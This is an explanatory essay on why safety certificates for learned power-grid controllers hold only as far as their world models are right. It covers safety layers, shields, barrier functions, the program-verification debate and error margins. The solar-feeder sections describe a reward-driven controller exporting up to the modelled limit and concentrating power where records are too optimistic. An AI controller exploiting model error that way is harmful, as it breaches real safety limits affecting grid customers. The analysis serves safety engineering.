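# Why safety guarantees for learned controllers are only as good as the world model behind them

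## Learned grid controllers and the guarantees attached to them

A learned controller is a program that chooses control actions by a rule it acquired in training, usually through trial and error in a simulator, rather than one written by an engineer. Engineers have built learned controllers for data-centre cooling, gas turbines and, mostly in simulation, electric power grids. Nobody can tell by inspecting a trained neural network what it will do in every situation, so researchers try to attach a safety guarantee, which is a mathematical argument that the controller, perhaps with a protective component around it, will keep the system within stated limits. The argument is about a mathematical description of the system, called the world model, so it applies to the real system only as far as that description is right in the respects that matter.

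Power grids are a good place to study how much a safety guarantee depends on the world model behind it. The physics is well understood, operators measure a great deal, and people can often quantify how wrong a grid model is. The evidence is limited, though, because most of what researchers know about learned grid controllers comes from simulators, and the relevant real blackouts happened under conventional operation.

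### What a grid operator controls, and what the operator knows

A power grid can be modeled as a network. Its nodes are buses, the points where lines, generators and customers' loads meet, and its edges are the lines and transformers that carry power between them. Alternating-current power has two components, active and reactive. Active power does useful work, such as turning motors and heating kettles. Reactive power flows back and forth between generators and the electric and magnetic fields of equipment. It delivers no net energy, but voltage depends heavily on it, falling where reactive power is short and rising where there is a surplus.

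The voltage at every bus must stay within a band, because equipment malfunctions outside it. Engineers state the band in per unit (pu), as a fraction of the nominal voltage, so a band of 0.95 to 1.05 pu on a 230-kilovolt bus runs from 218.5 to 241.5 kilovolts. Lines have thermal limits, because current heats the conductor, and an overheated line sags towards the ground or is damaged. Engineers usually measure a line's loading by the ratio ρ, its flow divided by its limit, so a ρ above 1 is an overload.

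A grid operator sets generator outputs and voltages, transformer ratios and switches, but cannot send power down a chosen line. The flows follow from the power-flow equations, which have a full nonlinear form (AC) and a linear approximation (DC). The switches determine the topology, meaning what connects to what. Many substations have two busbars joined by a switch called the busbar coupler. Opening it splits one bus into two and redistributes power across the surrounding region. This costs almost nothing, whereas paying power stations to change their output is expensive. *GridOptions Tool*, by Viebahn, Kop and colleagues, describes this kind of switching as largely unexploited at TenneT, the Dutch transmission operator, because there are so many possible switch combinations. Operators also want each configuration to survive the loss of any single element (the N-1 rule), which multiplies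 the number of cases to check.

Nor does the operator know the state of the grid directly. Meters report with noise, gaps and delays. A program called a state estimator takes the readings $z_i$ and searches for the bus voltages $x$ that fit them best, typically by minimising

$$\sum_i \frac{(z_i - h_i(x))^2}{\sigma_i^2}$$

where $\sigma_i$ is the expected error of meter $i$ and $h_i(x)$ is the reading that meter should show if the voltages were $x$. The functions $h_i$ come from the network model, from its topology and its line parameters. So a controller's input already carries assumptions about the grid before anyone has proved anything. In the Chinese provincial control centre described in *Perspectives on Soft Actor–Critic (SAC)-Aided Operational Control Strategies for Modern Power Systems* (2025), the system captures a snapshot of this kind every five minutes, and the learned controller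 works from it. In *Data-Assimilation-Assisted Reinforcement Learning for Power Grid Control under Load Uncertainty* (2026) the controller's information about loads is itself an estimate.

### Voltage control and topology control

Reinforcement learning is the training method behind nearly all of these controllers. At each step the program receives an observation $s_t$, picks an action $a_t$ and gets a number, the reward $r_t$. Training adjusts the program's neural network so as to make the expected total reward

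$$J = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\Big]$$

as large as possible, where the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, gives later rewards less weight.

In voltage control, the observation is a list of bus voltages, often with line flows and device settings. An early system called GridMind, described in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Electric Transmission Voltage Control* (2020), worked on a standard 14-bus test grid, and each of its actions specified voltage set points for all five generators. *Implementing Deep Reinforcement Learning-Based Grid Voltage Control in Real-World Power Systems* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a study with the New England grid operator, describes a typical reward. The controller earns a positive reward if every bus is between 0.95 and 1.05 pu, a penalty if some bus is outside that band but all are between 0.8 and 1.2 pu, and a much larger penalty if any voltage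 is outside the wider band or the power-flow equations have no solution. The East China controller adjusts more kinds of equipment, including transformer taps and switchable capacitors. Its developers collected about 9,000 operating snapshots, trained it on about 6,000 and tested it on the rest, where it cleared every voltage violation within two rounds of adjustment.

A topology controller monitors line loadings and switches grid connections when a line nears or exceeds its limit. In the scheme of *Centrally Coordinated Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Power Grid Topology Control* (2025), the controller does nothing while the grid is in its goal state and uses its learned part only when the grid leaves that state. In *Exploring grid topology reconfiguration using a simple deep reinforcement learning approach*, Subramanian, Viebahn and Tindemans (2020) trained a switching agent on a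 single well-chosen scenario, then had it run the 14-bus grid for a simulated week at a time. It succeeded in 965 of 1,000 scenarios. That is impressive for a simple baseline, but if those weeks were typical, a control room would see a failure every six or seven months.

### Why a penalty guarantees nothing

Harsher penalties for violations don't rule them out, because training maximises expected reward, and a rare violation may lower that only slightly. Suppose a violation loses 100 points and a risky switching move causes one once in every thousand uses. The expected loss is 0.1 points per use. If the move gains 0.2 points elsewhere, it raises the expected reward, so training will favour it.

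A larger penalty shifts the point of balance but creates other problems. Su, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning Methods for Modern Power Systems*, note that too small a weight lets the controller ignore the constraint, while too large a weight makes it overcautious and stops it exploring. With a weight in between, the trained controller may stay close to the constraint boundary and occasionally cross it. Lagrangian relaxation, the most common technique in the field, tunes the weight automatically during training, but Su and colleagues still classify the result as a soft constraint, with minor violations frequent in practice.

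A penalty for unsafe actions, however large, teaches the network only about situations similar to those in its training. In *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation*, Malik (2026) argues that safety should therefore be handled entirely outside the reward, because a heavily penalised controller may still choose an unsafe action in an operating regime it has never encountered.

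### The three parts of a guarantee

A guarantee needs a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. In a toy case that illustrates all three, a neural network sets the voltage at the sending end of a single line that feeds a neighbourhood. A simple limiter holds the neural network's output between 1.02 and 1.05 pu.

The world model is a standard simplified formula for the voltage at the far end,

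$$V_{\text{end}} = V_{\text{source}} - (R P + X Q)$$

with line resistance $R = 0.04$ and reactance $X = 0.06$, an active load $P$ anywhere from 0 to 1 and a reactive load $Q$ anywhere from 0 to 0.3, all in per unit. The safety specification is the voltage band, $0.95 \le V_{\text{end}} \le 1.05$. The verifier, in a case this small, is arithmetic. The largest possible drop is 0.04 × 1 + 0.06 × 0.3 = 0.058, so the far-end voltage never falls below 1.02 − 0.058 = 0.962, and with no load it never exceeds 1.05. The outcome is a certificate: for every load in the assumed range, and whatever the neural network does, the voltage stays in the band.

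The great attraction of this approach is that the proof doesn't require understanding the neural network. It doesn't require measuring the line either, so if the line's resistance is really 0.06, the voltage can drop to 0.942 even though the proof is still valid.

The specification is a human choice too. The East China controller aims to keep the voltage on its high-voltage buses within a band of 0.97 to 1.07 pu, and a certificate for either band does not show whether the line overheats. Some AI researchers want to guarantee advanced AI in the same three-part form, with a world model that covers much more than a grid.

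### Four ways to attach one

The methods differ mainly in when the verifier runs and in how much of the world model it needs.

A safety layer sits between the controller and the grid. It takes in the current state and the proposed action $\tilde a$, and it computes the nearest action that satisfies the limits according to the model:

$$\min_a \|a - \tilde a\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad h(s) + g(s)^\top a \le \text{limit}$$

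The layer depends on the model through $g(s)$, the sensitivity of the constrained quantity to each control. If the proposed set point would put a bus at 1.06 pu against a limit of 1.05, and the bus voltage rises by 0.5 pu for each unit increase in the set point, the layer lowers the set point by 0.02. In the original version, a neural network learns the sensitivities, and the layer assumes that at most one limit is at risk of violation at a time, so the correction has a closed-form solution. Su and colleagues doubt both simplifications for grids, where the equations are nonlinear and several limits can bind at once.

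A gate predicts what a proposed action will do and then approves or rejects it. A shield is a gate that also supplies a replacement. (Su and colleagues use "shield" only for rules that designers compute before training.) Malik's shield simulates the grid one step ahead and rejects any action after which some line would have ρ above 1. It then searches a short list of precomputed remedies for a safe action that differs from the proposal in as few controls as possible. The world model here is the whole simulator. Malik writes the grid's evolution as $s_{t+1} = f(s_t, a_t, w_t)$, where $w_t$ stands for disturbances such as load swings and line outages. The shield's test uses $f(s_t, \tilde a_t)$, which omits $w_t$, so the check covers the next step only if nothing unexpected happens during it.

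His results all come from the Grid2Op simulator. On a 14-bus grid without injected outages, in episodes capped at 200 steps, the unshielded controller lasted 164.3 steps on average and the shielded one 187.6. The shield is supposed to enforce safety whatever the quality of the controller, but a random policy behind it lasted only 102.1 steps on average, about half the episode. One likely reason is that a one-step check can allow a series of moves, each harmless by itself, that leads to a state with no safe move left.

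Barrier functions deal with this by limiting how fast the system may approach a boundary. The designer picks a function $h$ that is positive inside the safe set, for example $h = 1.05 - V$, and a filter then permits only actions for which

$$h(s_{t+1}) \ge (1-\kappa)\, h(s_t), \qquad 0 < \kappa \le 1.$$

With κ = 0.2 and a voltage of 1.03, the margin of 0.02 may shrink to no less than 0.016 in the next step. If the condition holds at every step, $h$ never goes negative. To apply the rule, a filter must predict the grid's response to each action and compute $h(s_{t+1})$ from it. Someone must also have shown that a permissible action always exists. The term "barrier function" also has a weaker meaning in this literature. The methods that Su and colleagues review under that name add a logarithmic term to the training objective, which falls towards minus infinity at the boundary. Su and colleagues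 count this steep penalty as a soft constraint.

Lyapunov conditions concern stability, meaning whether the grid settles down after a disturbance. The designer finds an energy-like function $V(x)$ that is zero at the desired operating point and positive everywhere else, then restricts the controller so that $V$ always falls as the system moves. The verifier works mostly in advance, on the equations of motion, which for frequency control include each generator's inertia and damping and the strength of the lines between buses. Su and colleagues cite a frequency controller whose structure satisfies the condition, so training cannot break it, and a voltage controller that obtains stability by capping how steeply its output can respond. Stability does not guarantee that the grid stays within its limits, since a voltage can exceed its limit, reaching 1.08 pu for example, before it returns to 1.0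 pu.

Su and colleagues list safety layers, shields, Lyapunov methods and projection methods among the techniques that can enforce hard constraints. Projection methods push the trained rule itself back into a safe set at each update. Su and colleagues add that even these hard constraints can be violated briefly or locally when the design doesn't match reality, and they want external checks, fallbacks and operating margins as well.

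### How far learned controllers run real grids

As of late 2026, there are very few reports of controllers trained by reinforcement learning setting voltages or throwing switches on a transmission grid without a person or a conventional system as backup. Shi and colleagues called operational deployment "nascent" in 2024, and Malik called it limited in April 2026.

China has come closest. According to *On Training Effective Reinforcement Learning Agents for Real-time Power Grid Operation*, a prototype that regulates voltages and losses went into the control centre of the Jiangsu provincial grid company by 2020 and exchanged data with the centre's energy management system every five minutes. The later East China work also ran in a provincial control centre, on top of the existing automatic voltage and generation controls. In its design, a power-flow solver verifies each action before it is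 implemented. The published performance figures come from recorded operating snapshots and power-flow software.

The strongest example of automatic AI control in a transmission control room is the Optimizer Autopilot at Swissgrid, Switzerland's national transmission operator. Swissgrid (2026) reports that the system activates balancing energy fully automatically while operators keep an overview, and that it went into productive operation in the first half of 2025. Its job is narrow. According to Swissgrid's *Optimizer Autopilot* page, the program selects which reserve product to use when generation and consumption drift apart, and saves the automatic reserve for critical situations. A Swissgrid job advertisement describes the core as machine-learning models and optimisation problems, so it would be a mistake to cite the system as an example of reinforcement learning.

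Elsewhere, the software advises human operators. TenneT's GridOptions tool screens topologies for nine Dutch substations with the fast linear equations, rechecks 20 to 30 strategies a day with the full equations, and leaves the choice to the operator. It uses search and optimisation, with no trained controller. NESO, Britain's system operator, counted 13 transmission operators with partly developed topology-optimisation tools in operation, mostly as control-room support, and judged the technology to be at an early stage. Aftab Khan, chief strategy officer of PJM, a large US grid operator, wrote in *First GridAdvance Summit Explores Applying AI to the RTO* (October 2026) that "We're not talking about autonomous operation of the grid."

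Gates are now used with language models too. *LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids* (Rojas, Albassam and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a language model plans a grid study but can report a number only if a trusted solver produced it and it passed a check against physical limits. Their diagnostic agent repaired 17 of 39 simulated outage cases.

Reinforcement learning controls real equipment at the edges of the power system, where a mistake does little harm or stays local. Su and colleagues list four gas turbines in Dubai, commercial cooling systems where DeepMind and Google saved about 9% and 13% of energy at two sites, and four coal-fired plants in China. The coal-plant controller raised combustion efficiency by at most about half a percentage point in trials of about an hour. It used Lagrangian relaxation, which offers no strict guarantee. Su and colleagues advise against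 using learned controllers for now in core grid dispatch and in the relays that must isolate a fault within milliseconds.

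## What a safety proof establishes and how model error enters it

Anyone who trusts a certificate for a grid controller is trusting a short argument:

1. In the world model M, the controller always meets the safety specification.
2. M covers the real grid in the respects that matter to the specification.
3. So the controller always meets the specification in the real grid.

The verifier proves line 1, and line 3 follows from lines 1 and 2. Any remaining doubt is about line 2, the coverage premise. It is a claim about cables, switches, customers and weather, so analyzing M alone cannot establish it.

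Let $B_M$ be the set of all histories (sequences of grid states) that M allows while the controller runs, $B_{\text{real}}$ the set of histories the real grid could go through under the same controller, and $S$ the set of acceptable histories. M covers the real grid if $B_{\text{real}} \subseteq B_M$. The verifier shows that $B_M \subseteq S$, so if M covers the real grid, then $B_{\text{real}} \subseteq S$ and the guarantee carries over. Coverage is sufficient but not strictly necessary, since M can be wrong about the exact voltage at noon as long as no real violation corresponds to an acceptable history in M.

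*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024), which proposes such guarantees for advanced AI systems, defines the two premises separately. The verifier's guarantee holds "with respect to the world model". A separate condition requires the world model to include every future effect relevant to the specification and, where feasible, to over-approximate the real system by allowing more behaviour than it can produce.

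### The quarrel over program verification

Computer scientists argued over the coverage premise in the 1980s while trying to prove ordinary programs correct. McCarthy (1989), in *The Very Idea of Program Verification*, traces such proofs back to Alan Turing and John von Neumann, who each showed how to prove a small program correct.

*The Limits of Correctness* (Smith, 1985), a paper for a symposium on unintentional nuclear war, begins with a false alarm. On 5 October 1960, the American early-warning station at Thule, Greenland, indicated that a large contingent of Soviet missiles was heading for the United States. The moon had risen and was reflecting the station's radar signals. The people who met to assess the threat didn't believe the warning, partly because Khrushchev was in New York.

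Smith argues that a proof of correctness would not have prevented the alarm. A designer writes both the program and its specification in terms of some model of the world, and the proof shows that the two agree. The designers at Thule had left the moon out of their model, so even a flawless proof would not have accounted for it. Smith's diagram places the model between the computer and the world. Logicians have an exact theory of how programs relate to models, but Smith wrote that "we have no theory" of how models relate to the world. He wanted his colleagues to call their results "relative consistency" instead of "correctness".

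Smith didn't think more careful designers would solve the problem. A model has to leave things out or nobody could compute with it, but an action takes place in the whole world, including the parts the model omits. His example is a traffic light that senses waiting vehicles by their metal and so tends to miss bicycles. Ladkin (1996), in *Limiting Program Verification*, a reply to Smith, shares the worry about such failures and observes that carelessness explains some of them, but others are subtle enough that only experience revealed them.

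Smith's point about simulation matters most for learned grid controllers. A simulator is itself a model, so running a program in one tests the program against the model without testing the model itself. In Malik's tests, for instance, the same simulator produced both the shield's predictions and the survival times, so the scores could not have revealed any errors in how it represents real grids.

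The philosopher James Fetzer argued in *Program Verification: The Very Idea* (1988) that deductive proof suits algorithms, which are logical structures, but cannot apply to programs, which make things happen in physical machines. He wrote that a completely reliable method of guaranteeing what a program will do was "not even a theoretical possibility".

In *Editorial Process Verification* (1989), a letter with ten signatures, Ardis, Basili and colleagues called Fetzer's article "ill-informed, irresponsible, and dangerous". They mainly objected that nobody in the field had promised an absolute guarantee about hardware, and that many technical papers had already stated the limits carefully. Fetzer replied that he was attacking a view the computer scientist Tony Hoare had published, that one can deduce from a program's text all the consequences of executing it. He also restated his position in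 a form that is hard to dispute, saying that absolute verification, which is conclusive, doesn't apply to physical systems, and that the relative verification that does apply to them is inconclusive.

Barwise (1989), in *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness*, collected the calmer replies. Bevier, Young and a different Smith answered that verification is a physical science whose purpose is accurate prediction. They argued that a real logic gate behaves so nearly like its mathematical counterpart that the gap hardly matters, and that anyone who rejects this kind of reasoning must reject physics as well. Dobson and Randell held that one can falsify but never prove the hypothesis that a program will execute correctly, and that a proof rules out only certain kinds of error. Ladkin (2019), in the mailing-list post *Fetzer*, refuted the impossibility claim in a few lines. If the specification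 is a statement that is always true, then every program provably meets it, on any hardware. The example is deliberately silly, but it shows that whether a proof needs a world model, and how much that model must get right, depends on what the specification requires of the outside world.

Barwise thought that both sides kept confusing a mathematical model with the thing modelled, a mistake he named the Fallacy of Identification. When a reader complained that he had left the words "in any given environment" out of a quotation from Hoare, Barwise replied that they settled nothing, because "environment" could mean the physical surroundings or a mathematical model of them. His most useful distinction is between a correct program and a correct computer system. Proving a program correct requires a model of the computer, which engineers designed and understand well. Proving a whole system correct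 also requires a model of its surroundings and users, which he thought were much harder to model than the computer or the solar system.

In a power grid, the physics of a line is about as well understood as the workings of a chip, but what customers will switch on and whether a maintenance crew left a breaker open are facts about the grid's surroundings.

Fetzer was right that a proof alone can't establish how a physical machine will behave. His serious critics didn't dispute this, only whether it was fatal to verification. For computer chips it plainly isn't, because there is enormous evidence that chips behave like their models. Nancy Leveson, one of the ten signatories, later wrote in a column quoted by the blogger egdaylight that formal verification can show "only the consistency of two formal models", which is very close to Smith's view. Lee (2015) makes the same point in *The Past,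 Present and Future of Cyber-Physical Systems* about engineers who call a differential equation "the system" and then say that the system is stable. Lee writes that any definitive statement about stability or safety is arguably a statement about a model. The Lyapunov certificates for frequency and voltage controllers are statements about models in this sense.

### Sixteen bugs in three verified systems

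This debate relied mostly on examples. In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) instead counted the bugs they could find in three systems, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, whose developers had proved them correct with proofs that a computer checks line by line. Each system runs one service on several servers and has to keep the servers' copies of the data consistent even when machines crash or messages get lost. The researchers read the code and the specifications, duplicated and reordered network packets, interrupted disk writes, and found 16 bugs.

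| Where the bug lay | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Shim layer (unverified code that links the verified part to the network, the disk and the operating system) | 11 | A server crashes if a client's request arrives in two pieces |
| Specification | 2 | A version that executes duplicate requests twice still passes |
| Verification tools | 3 | The build tool reports success after the prover has crashed |
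| The verified protocols themselves | 0 | |

Most of the bugs were failures of coverage. Chapar's algorithms assume a reliable network, but its servers exchanged updates over UDP, an internet protocol that can drop or duplicate packets. When a packet arrived twice, the server applied an old update on top of a newer one, and a client could then see the reply to a message without seeing the message. The developers answered, correctly, that the consistency property holds if the communication assumptions hold. Their proof was valid, but UDP did not meet those assumptions.

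One of the Verdi bugs was in code that a tool had generated from the verified part. If a server fell more than 500,000 requests behind and then tried to catch up, a recursive function on the leading server ran out of stack memory and crashed it. The proof didn't account for memory running out. Nine of the eleven shim-layer bugs made servers crash or hang, which is serious in systems meant to keep a service running when machines fail.

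The tool bugs show that even line 1 of the argument requires some trust in the tools. IronFleet's build tool misread the prover's output after a crash and passed any program, even one that asserted something false.

Fonseca and colleagues changed seven lines of IronFleet to switch off its handling of duplicate requests, and the altered version still passed verification against its specification. IronFleet's developers said they had never meant the specification to cover duplicates. In Smith's simpler example, a program that must split a number into two factors is given 14 and returns 1 and 14, which fully meets its specification. *The Singapore Consensus* (Tegmark, Mindermann and colleagues, 2025) uses the standard engineering terms for this distinction. Verification means checking "did I build the system right?" and validation means checking "did I build the right system?" A certificate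 provides verification, relative to M.

Still, the study is good news for proofs. Fonseca and colleagues spent more than eight months on the work, looked specifically for mistakes in the verified protocols, and found none, even though these protocols are notoriously hard to implement. In one year of bug reports for four unverified systems of the same general kind, they counted 12 protocol bugs. The comparison is uneven, since the unverified systems are much larger, do more and have many more users, and three research prototypes are a small sample. But it fits the idea that a proof protects what it covers, and that bugs arise where its assumptions meet the parts it doesn't cover. The team built a set of tests aimed only at those meeting points, and it detects 13 of the 16 bugs the study found. Someone checking a certified grid controller could likewise spend the testing budget on the line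 records and the meters rather than on the proof.

### A feeder with the wrong resistance

In a grid, coverage can fail because of a single number. A feeder is a line that connects a substation to a neighbourhood. In this example the neighbourhood has solar panels and sends a surplus P back up the line, which raises the voltage at the far end. Yeh, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Online Learning for Robust Voltage Control Under Uncertain Grid Topology*, use a standard linear model for such networks:

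$$v = R\,p + X\,q + v^0 \mathbf{1}$$

Here $v$ lists the squared voltages at the buses, $p$ and $q$ list the active and reactive power that each bus injects, and $v^0$ is the squared voltage at the substation. The entry $R_{ij}$ is twice the total resistance of the lines that the routes from the substation to buses $i$ and $j$ have in common, and $X$ does the same for reactance. With a single line, no reactive power and a substation at 1.0 pu, the model shrinks to

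$$V^2 = 1 + 2rP.$$

The formula neglects losses, but suppose for now that it is exact and that only the resistance is uncertain. The utility's records give r = 0.04, but the installed cable is thinner than recorded, and its true resistance is 0.064. The upper voltage limit is 1.05 pu, so $V^2$ may not exceed 1.1025.

| Power exported, P (pu) | Voltage in the model (r = 0.04) | True voltage (r = 0.064) |
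|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 1.020 | 1.032 |
| 0.80 | 1.032 | 1.050 |
| 1.00 | 1.039 | 1.062 |
| 1.28 | 1.050 | 1.079 |

At P = 1.0, a verifier using the records calculates a voltage of 1.039 pu, well within the limit, but the real voltage is 1.062 pu. At P = 0.5, the record is just as wrong, but the error does no harm. An operator who has always exported half a unit might therefore use this model for years, find every "safe" verdict correct, and conclude that the model is good.

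Suppose a learned controller is rewarded for every unit of solar power it exports. Training in the model teaches it to raise P until the modelled voltage reaches the limit, at P = 0.1025 / 0.08 = 1.28. The real voltage is then 1.079 pu. The controller keeps within the limit in the model, but over a third of the power it exports is more than the real voltage limit allows.

As P rises, the error in the squared voltage, 2 × 0.024 × P, grows, while the slack that could absorb it, 0.1025 − 0.08P, shrinks. At P = 1.0 the certificate would still hold if the true resistance were up to 28% above the recorded one. At P = 1.28 it tolerates no error, and a true resistance just 5% above the recorded one gives 1.052 pu. An error that causes no violation under cautious operation can therefore cause one when a controller optimises against the limit.

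The same happens in systems other than solar feeders. Optimisation tends to push a controller towards the edge of the modelled safe set whenever the reward increases in that direction, because the controller can keep gaining reward until it reaches a limit. A safety layer has the same effect by design. It replaces a forbidden action with the nearest permitted one, which lies on the boundary, so every correction puts the modelled grid exactly at a limit.

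Model error does more harm when the controller uses the model to choose its actions. Suppose two feeders both have a true resistance of 0.05, but the records give 0.04 for one and 0.06 for the other. The records are right on average. But a controller that relies on them will export up to 1.28 on the feeder recorded as 0.04 and only 0.85 on the other. At those exports, the real voltages are 1.062 and 1.042. The errors cancel across the whole grid but not across the controller's choices, because it sends the most power where the model is too optimistic.

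Some objectives have the opposite effect. The objective for Yeh and colleagues' controller penalizes each deviation from the nominal voltage, which draws the controller toward the middle of the band. But it also penalizes changes in the controller's output, which favors doing no more than necessary.

### The margin that restores the guarantee

The obvious remedy is to stop short of the limit, and one can work out by how much. Write the real system as

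$$x_{t+1} = f(x_t, u_t) + w_t$$

where $x$ is the quantity with a limit, $u$ is the control action and $w$ is a disturbance such as a passing cloud. The controller has a model $\hat f$ and predicts $\hat x_{t+1} = \hat f(x_t,u_t)$. Subtracting the prediction from what really happens gives

$$x_{t+1} - \hat x_{t+1} = \big[f(x_t,u_t) - \hat f(x_t,u_t)\big] + w_t.$$

The real next state can differ from the predicted one by at most $k$, the largest effect of model error plus the largest disturbance. If the controller takes only actions whose predicted result is at least $k$ inside every limit, the real result stays within the limits.

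Yeh and colleagues prove this for voltages. In their system the squared voltages change by $Xu + w$ when the controller changes its reactive power by $u$. Their controller has an estimate $\hat X$ of the true matrix $X$. If the distance between the two matrices is at most $\rho$, then the model error moves no voltage by more than $\rho\|u\|$, and if no disturbance exceeds $\eta$, the margin is

$$k = \rho\,\|u\| + \eta.$$

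If the designer of the solar feeder's controller doesn't know the true resistance but is sure it is no higher than 0.064, the model error is at most 0.048P. The condition 0.08P + 0.048P ≤ 0.1025 then gives P ≤ 0.80, as the table would suggest. Allowing for a disturbance of 0.01 in the squared voltage as well lowers the limit to 0.72. The guarantee holds again, but the feeder loses more than a third of the exports that the uncorrected model allowed, and that energy is wasted if the records were right all along.

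Measurement reduces the margin needed. In the formula of Yeh and colleagues, $u$ is the change in the control setting, because the controller starts from the measured voltage, which already includes the real effect of its earlier actions. If the feeder is exporting 0.70 and the controller considers 0.80, the wrong resistance affects only the extra 0.10, and the error is at most 0.0048. A rough model is therefore enough for a controller that takes small steps and measures the result each time, but not for one that plans a large move by calculation alone.

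Disturbances may require a larger safety margin than model error. In Yeh and colleagues' case study of a 56-bus Californian network, the permitted band of squared voltage was 28.8 kV² wide. On each side, they reserved 10 kV² for disturbances, meaning sudden changes in load and solar output, and 0.1 kV² for model error. Together, the margins on both sides take up about 70% of the band. They chose 10 by rounding up the largest change in their 24 hours of measurements, which was about 8.6. Measurements from a stormier day might have led to a higher figure.

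The proof turns bounds on the errors into a safe distance from the limit, but somebody has to supply those bounds, and this is the weak point of any margin. Yeh and colleagues assume that the true matrix lies in a known set, arguing that an operator should know at least something about the network and the range of its line parameters. That is reasonable, but in their tests they built the set around the true matrix, so the assumption held automatically. A utility with bad records can't do that. They also have to assume that some available action always reaches the narrower band, since a margin is useless if the controller has no permissible action left.

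A margin replaces the assumption that the model is right, which is never true, with the assumption that it is wrong by no more than $k$, which may well be true and which people can check. For example, an experimenter can run a gate with deliberately wrong line parameters and count the violations.

### From one step to a year

Sometimes nobody can vouch for a hard bound on the error, and the best available claim is that the model will probably be good enough at the next step. A footnote by Dalrymple and colleagues extends such a claim over time. Suppose that a proof shows the controller meets its specification in the model for $n$ steps, and that the model is wrong with probability at most $\varepsilon$ at each step. Then the controller meets the specification in the real world with probability at least

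$$(1-\varepsilon)^n.$$

The model is right at the first step with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$. If it has been right at every step so far, it is right at the next one with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$, and these probabilities multiply. If the model is right throughout, the proof applies. If it goes wrong somewhere, the system may still be safe by luck, so the product is a lower bound on the probability of safety. The model counts as wrong only when its error is large enough to matter, because otherwise $\varepsilon$ would be 1 for every model. With a margin in place, this means that the error has exceeded the margin.

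A controller that acts every five minutes takes 288 steps a day and 105,120 a year.

| Chance per step that the model is wrong (ε) | Lower bound for a day | Lower bound for a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 75% | practically zero |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.7% | 35% |
| 1 in 1 million | 99.97% | 90% |
| 1 in 10 million | 99.997% | 99% |

Being 99% sure of safety for a whole year requires an $\varepsilon$ of about 1 in 10 million. For a model that is right 99.9% of the time, this bound guarantees almost nothing beyond a few days.

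The proof does not supply $\varepsilon$. The footnote's condition is that "we have reason to believe" the figure, and those reasons have to come from meter readings, equipment inspections and experience with similar grids. Direct testing is slow for error rates this low. If a model makes no harmful error in $N$ independent trials, we can be 95% confident that its error rate is below about $3/N$. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 10 million therefore takes about 30 million error-free trials, or roughly 300 years of five-minute steps on one grid.

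Trials on one grid aren't independent either, because a wrong resistance is wrong at every step. If the only source of error is a 1% chance that the feeder's record is bad, there is a 99% chance that the model is right all year, however many steps the year contains. Putting $\varepsilon$ = 0.01 into the formula would give practically zero, which is far too low. The same persistence also makes test results look better than they are. Ten million correct predictions on a feeder that never exports more than half a unit provide little more evidence than a single correct prediction.

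The last difficulty is that $\varepsilon$ must hold in the states the controller actually reaches, and a new controller reaches new states. In the solar feeder example, P was always below 0.8 in the historical data and the model's prediction of "safe" was right every time, so an analyst would estimate an $\varepsilon$ close to zero. The learned controller then begins to export more than 0.8, where that prediction is always wrong. If it did so at random in 1% of its steps, the chance of getting through a day without a violation would be about 6%. The environment can also change in response to the controller. Dalrymple and colleagues mention that human drivers may become more aggressive around self-driving cars once they are used to them, which would invalidate a safety record earned among more cautious drivers. An estimate of $\varepsilon$ from old data depends as much on which states the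 old controller visited as on the model itself. Finding out how accurate the model is in other states requires collecting data there, preferably with a safety margin wide enough to prevent harm if the model turns out to be wrong.

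## Guarantees proved on simplified power-flow equations

The solar feeder's certificate failed because of one wrong number. A utility could correct every number in its records and still have a wrong model, because many verifiers and safety layers for grids use simplified equations. Engineers know the full equations, so they can compute the error of the simplified ones at any operating point without testing on the grid. This kind of model error is therefore the easiest to study and probably the easiest to repair.

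### What the simplified equations leave out

The full AC equations balance power at every bus. Let $|V_i|$ be the voltage at bus $i$, and let $\theta_{im}$ be the phase angle between buses $i$ and $m$, meaning how far the alternating voltage at one runs ahead of the other. The active and reactive power that bus $i$ sends into the network are

$$P_i = |V_i| \sum_m |V_m| \,(G_{im}\cos\theta_{im} + B_{im}\sin\theta_{im})$$

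$$Q_i = |V_i| \sum_m |V_m| \,(G_{im}\sin\theta_{im} - B_{im}\cos\theta_{im})$$

where $G$ and $B$ come from the resistances and reactances of the lines. Because of the sines, cosines and products of voltages, a program has to solve these equations by repeated approximation, and searching for the best control action subject to them is slower still.

The DC approximation has nothing to do with direct current, except that its formula looks like Ohm's law. Baker (2019), in *Solutions of DC OPF are Never AC Feasible*, lists its assumptions: resistance is negligible next to reactance, phase angles are small (so $\sin\theta \approx \theta$ and $\cos\theta \approx 1$), every voltage is exactly 1.0 pu, and reactive flows are negligible next to active ones. The flow on a line with reactance $x_{im}$ is then simply

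$$P_{im} = \theta_{im} / x_{im}.$$

For a line with resistance 0.01 and reactance 0.1, whose end voltages are both 1.0 pu and 0.2 radians apart, the DC formula gives a flow of 2.00 at both ends. The full equations give 1.987 entering the line and 1.947 leaving it, with the difference of 0.04 lost as heat in the conductor.

In distribution grids, which branch out from a substation to customers, resistance is too large to ignore, so engineers use a different simplification. They start from the DistFlow equations. For a single line, with $P$ and $Q$ the power injected at the far end, these reduce to

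$$V_{\text{far}}^2 = V_{\text{near}}^2 + 2(rP + xQ) - (r^2 + x^2)\,\ell, \qquad \ell = \frac{P^2+Q^2}{V_{\text{far}}^2}$$

where $\ell$ is the squared current. Setting $\ell$ to zero gives LinDistFlow, the linear model behind the solar feeder's formula $V^2 = 1 + 2rP$.

| Equations | Line losses | Reactive power | Voltages |
|---|---|---|---|
| AC | included | included | included |
| DC | ignored | ignored | all fixed at 1.0 pu |
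| LinDistFlow | ignored | included | included, slightly too high |

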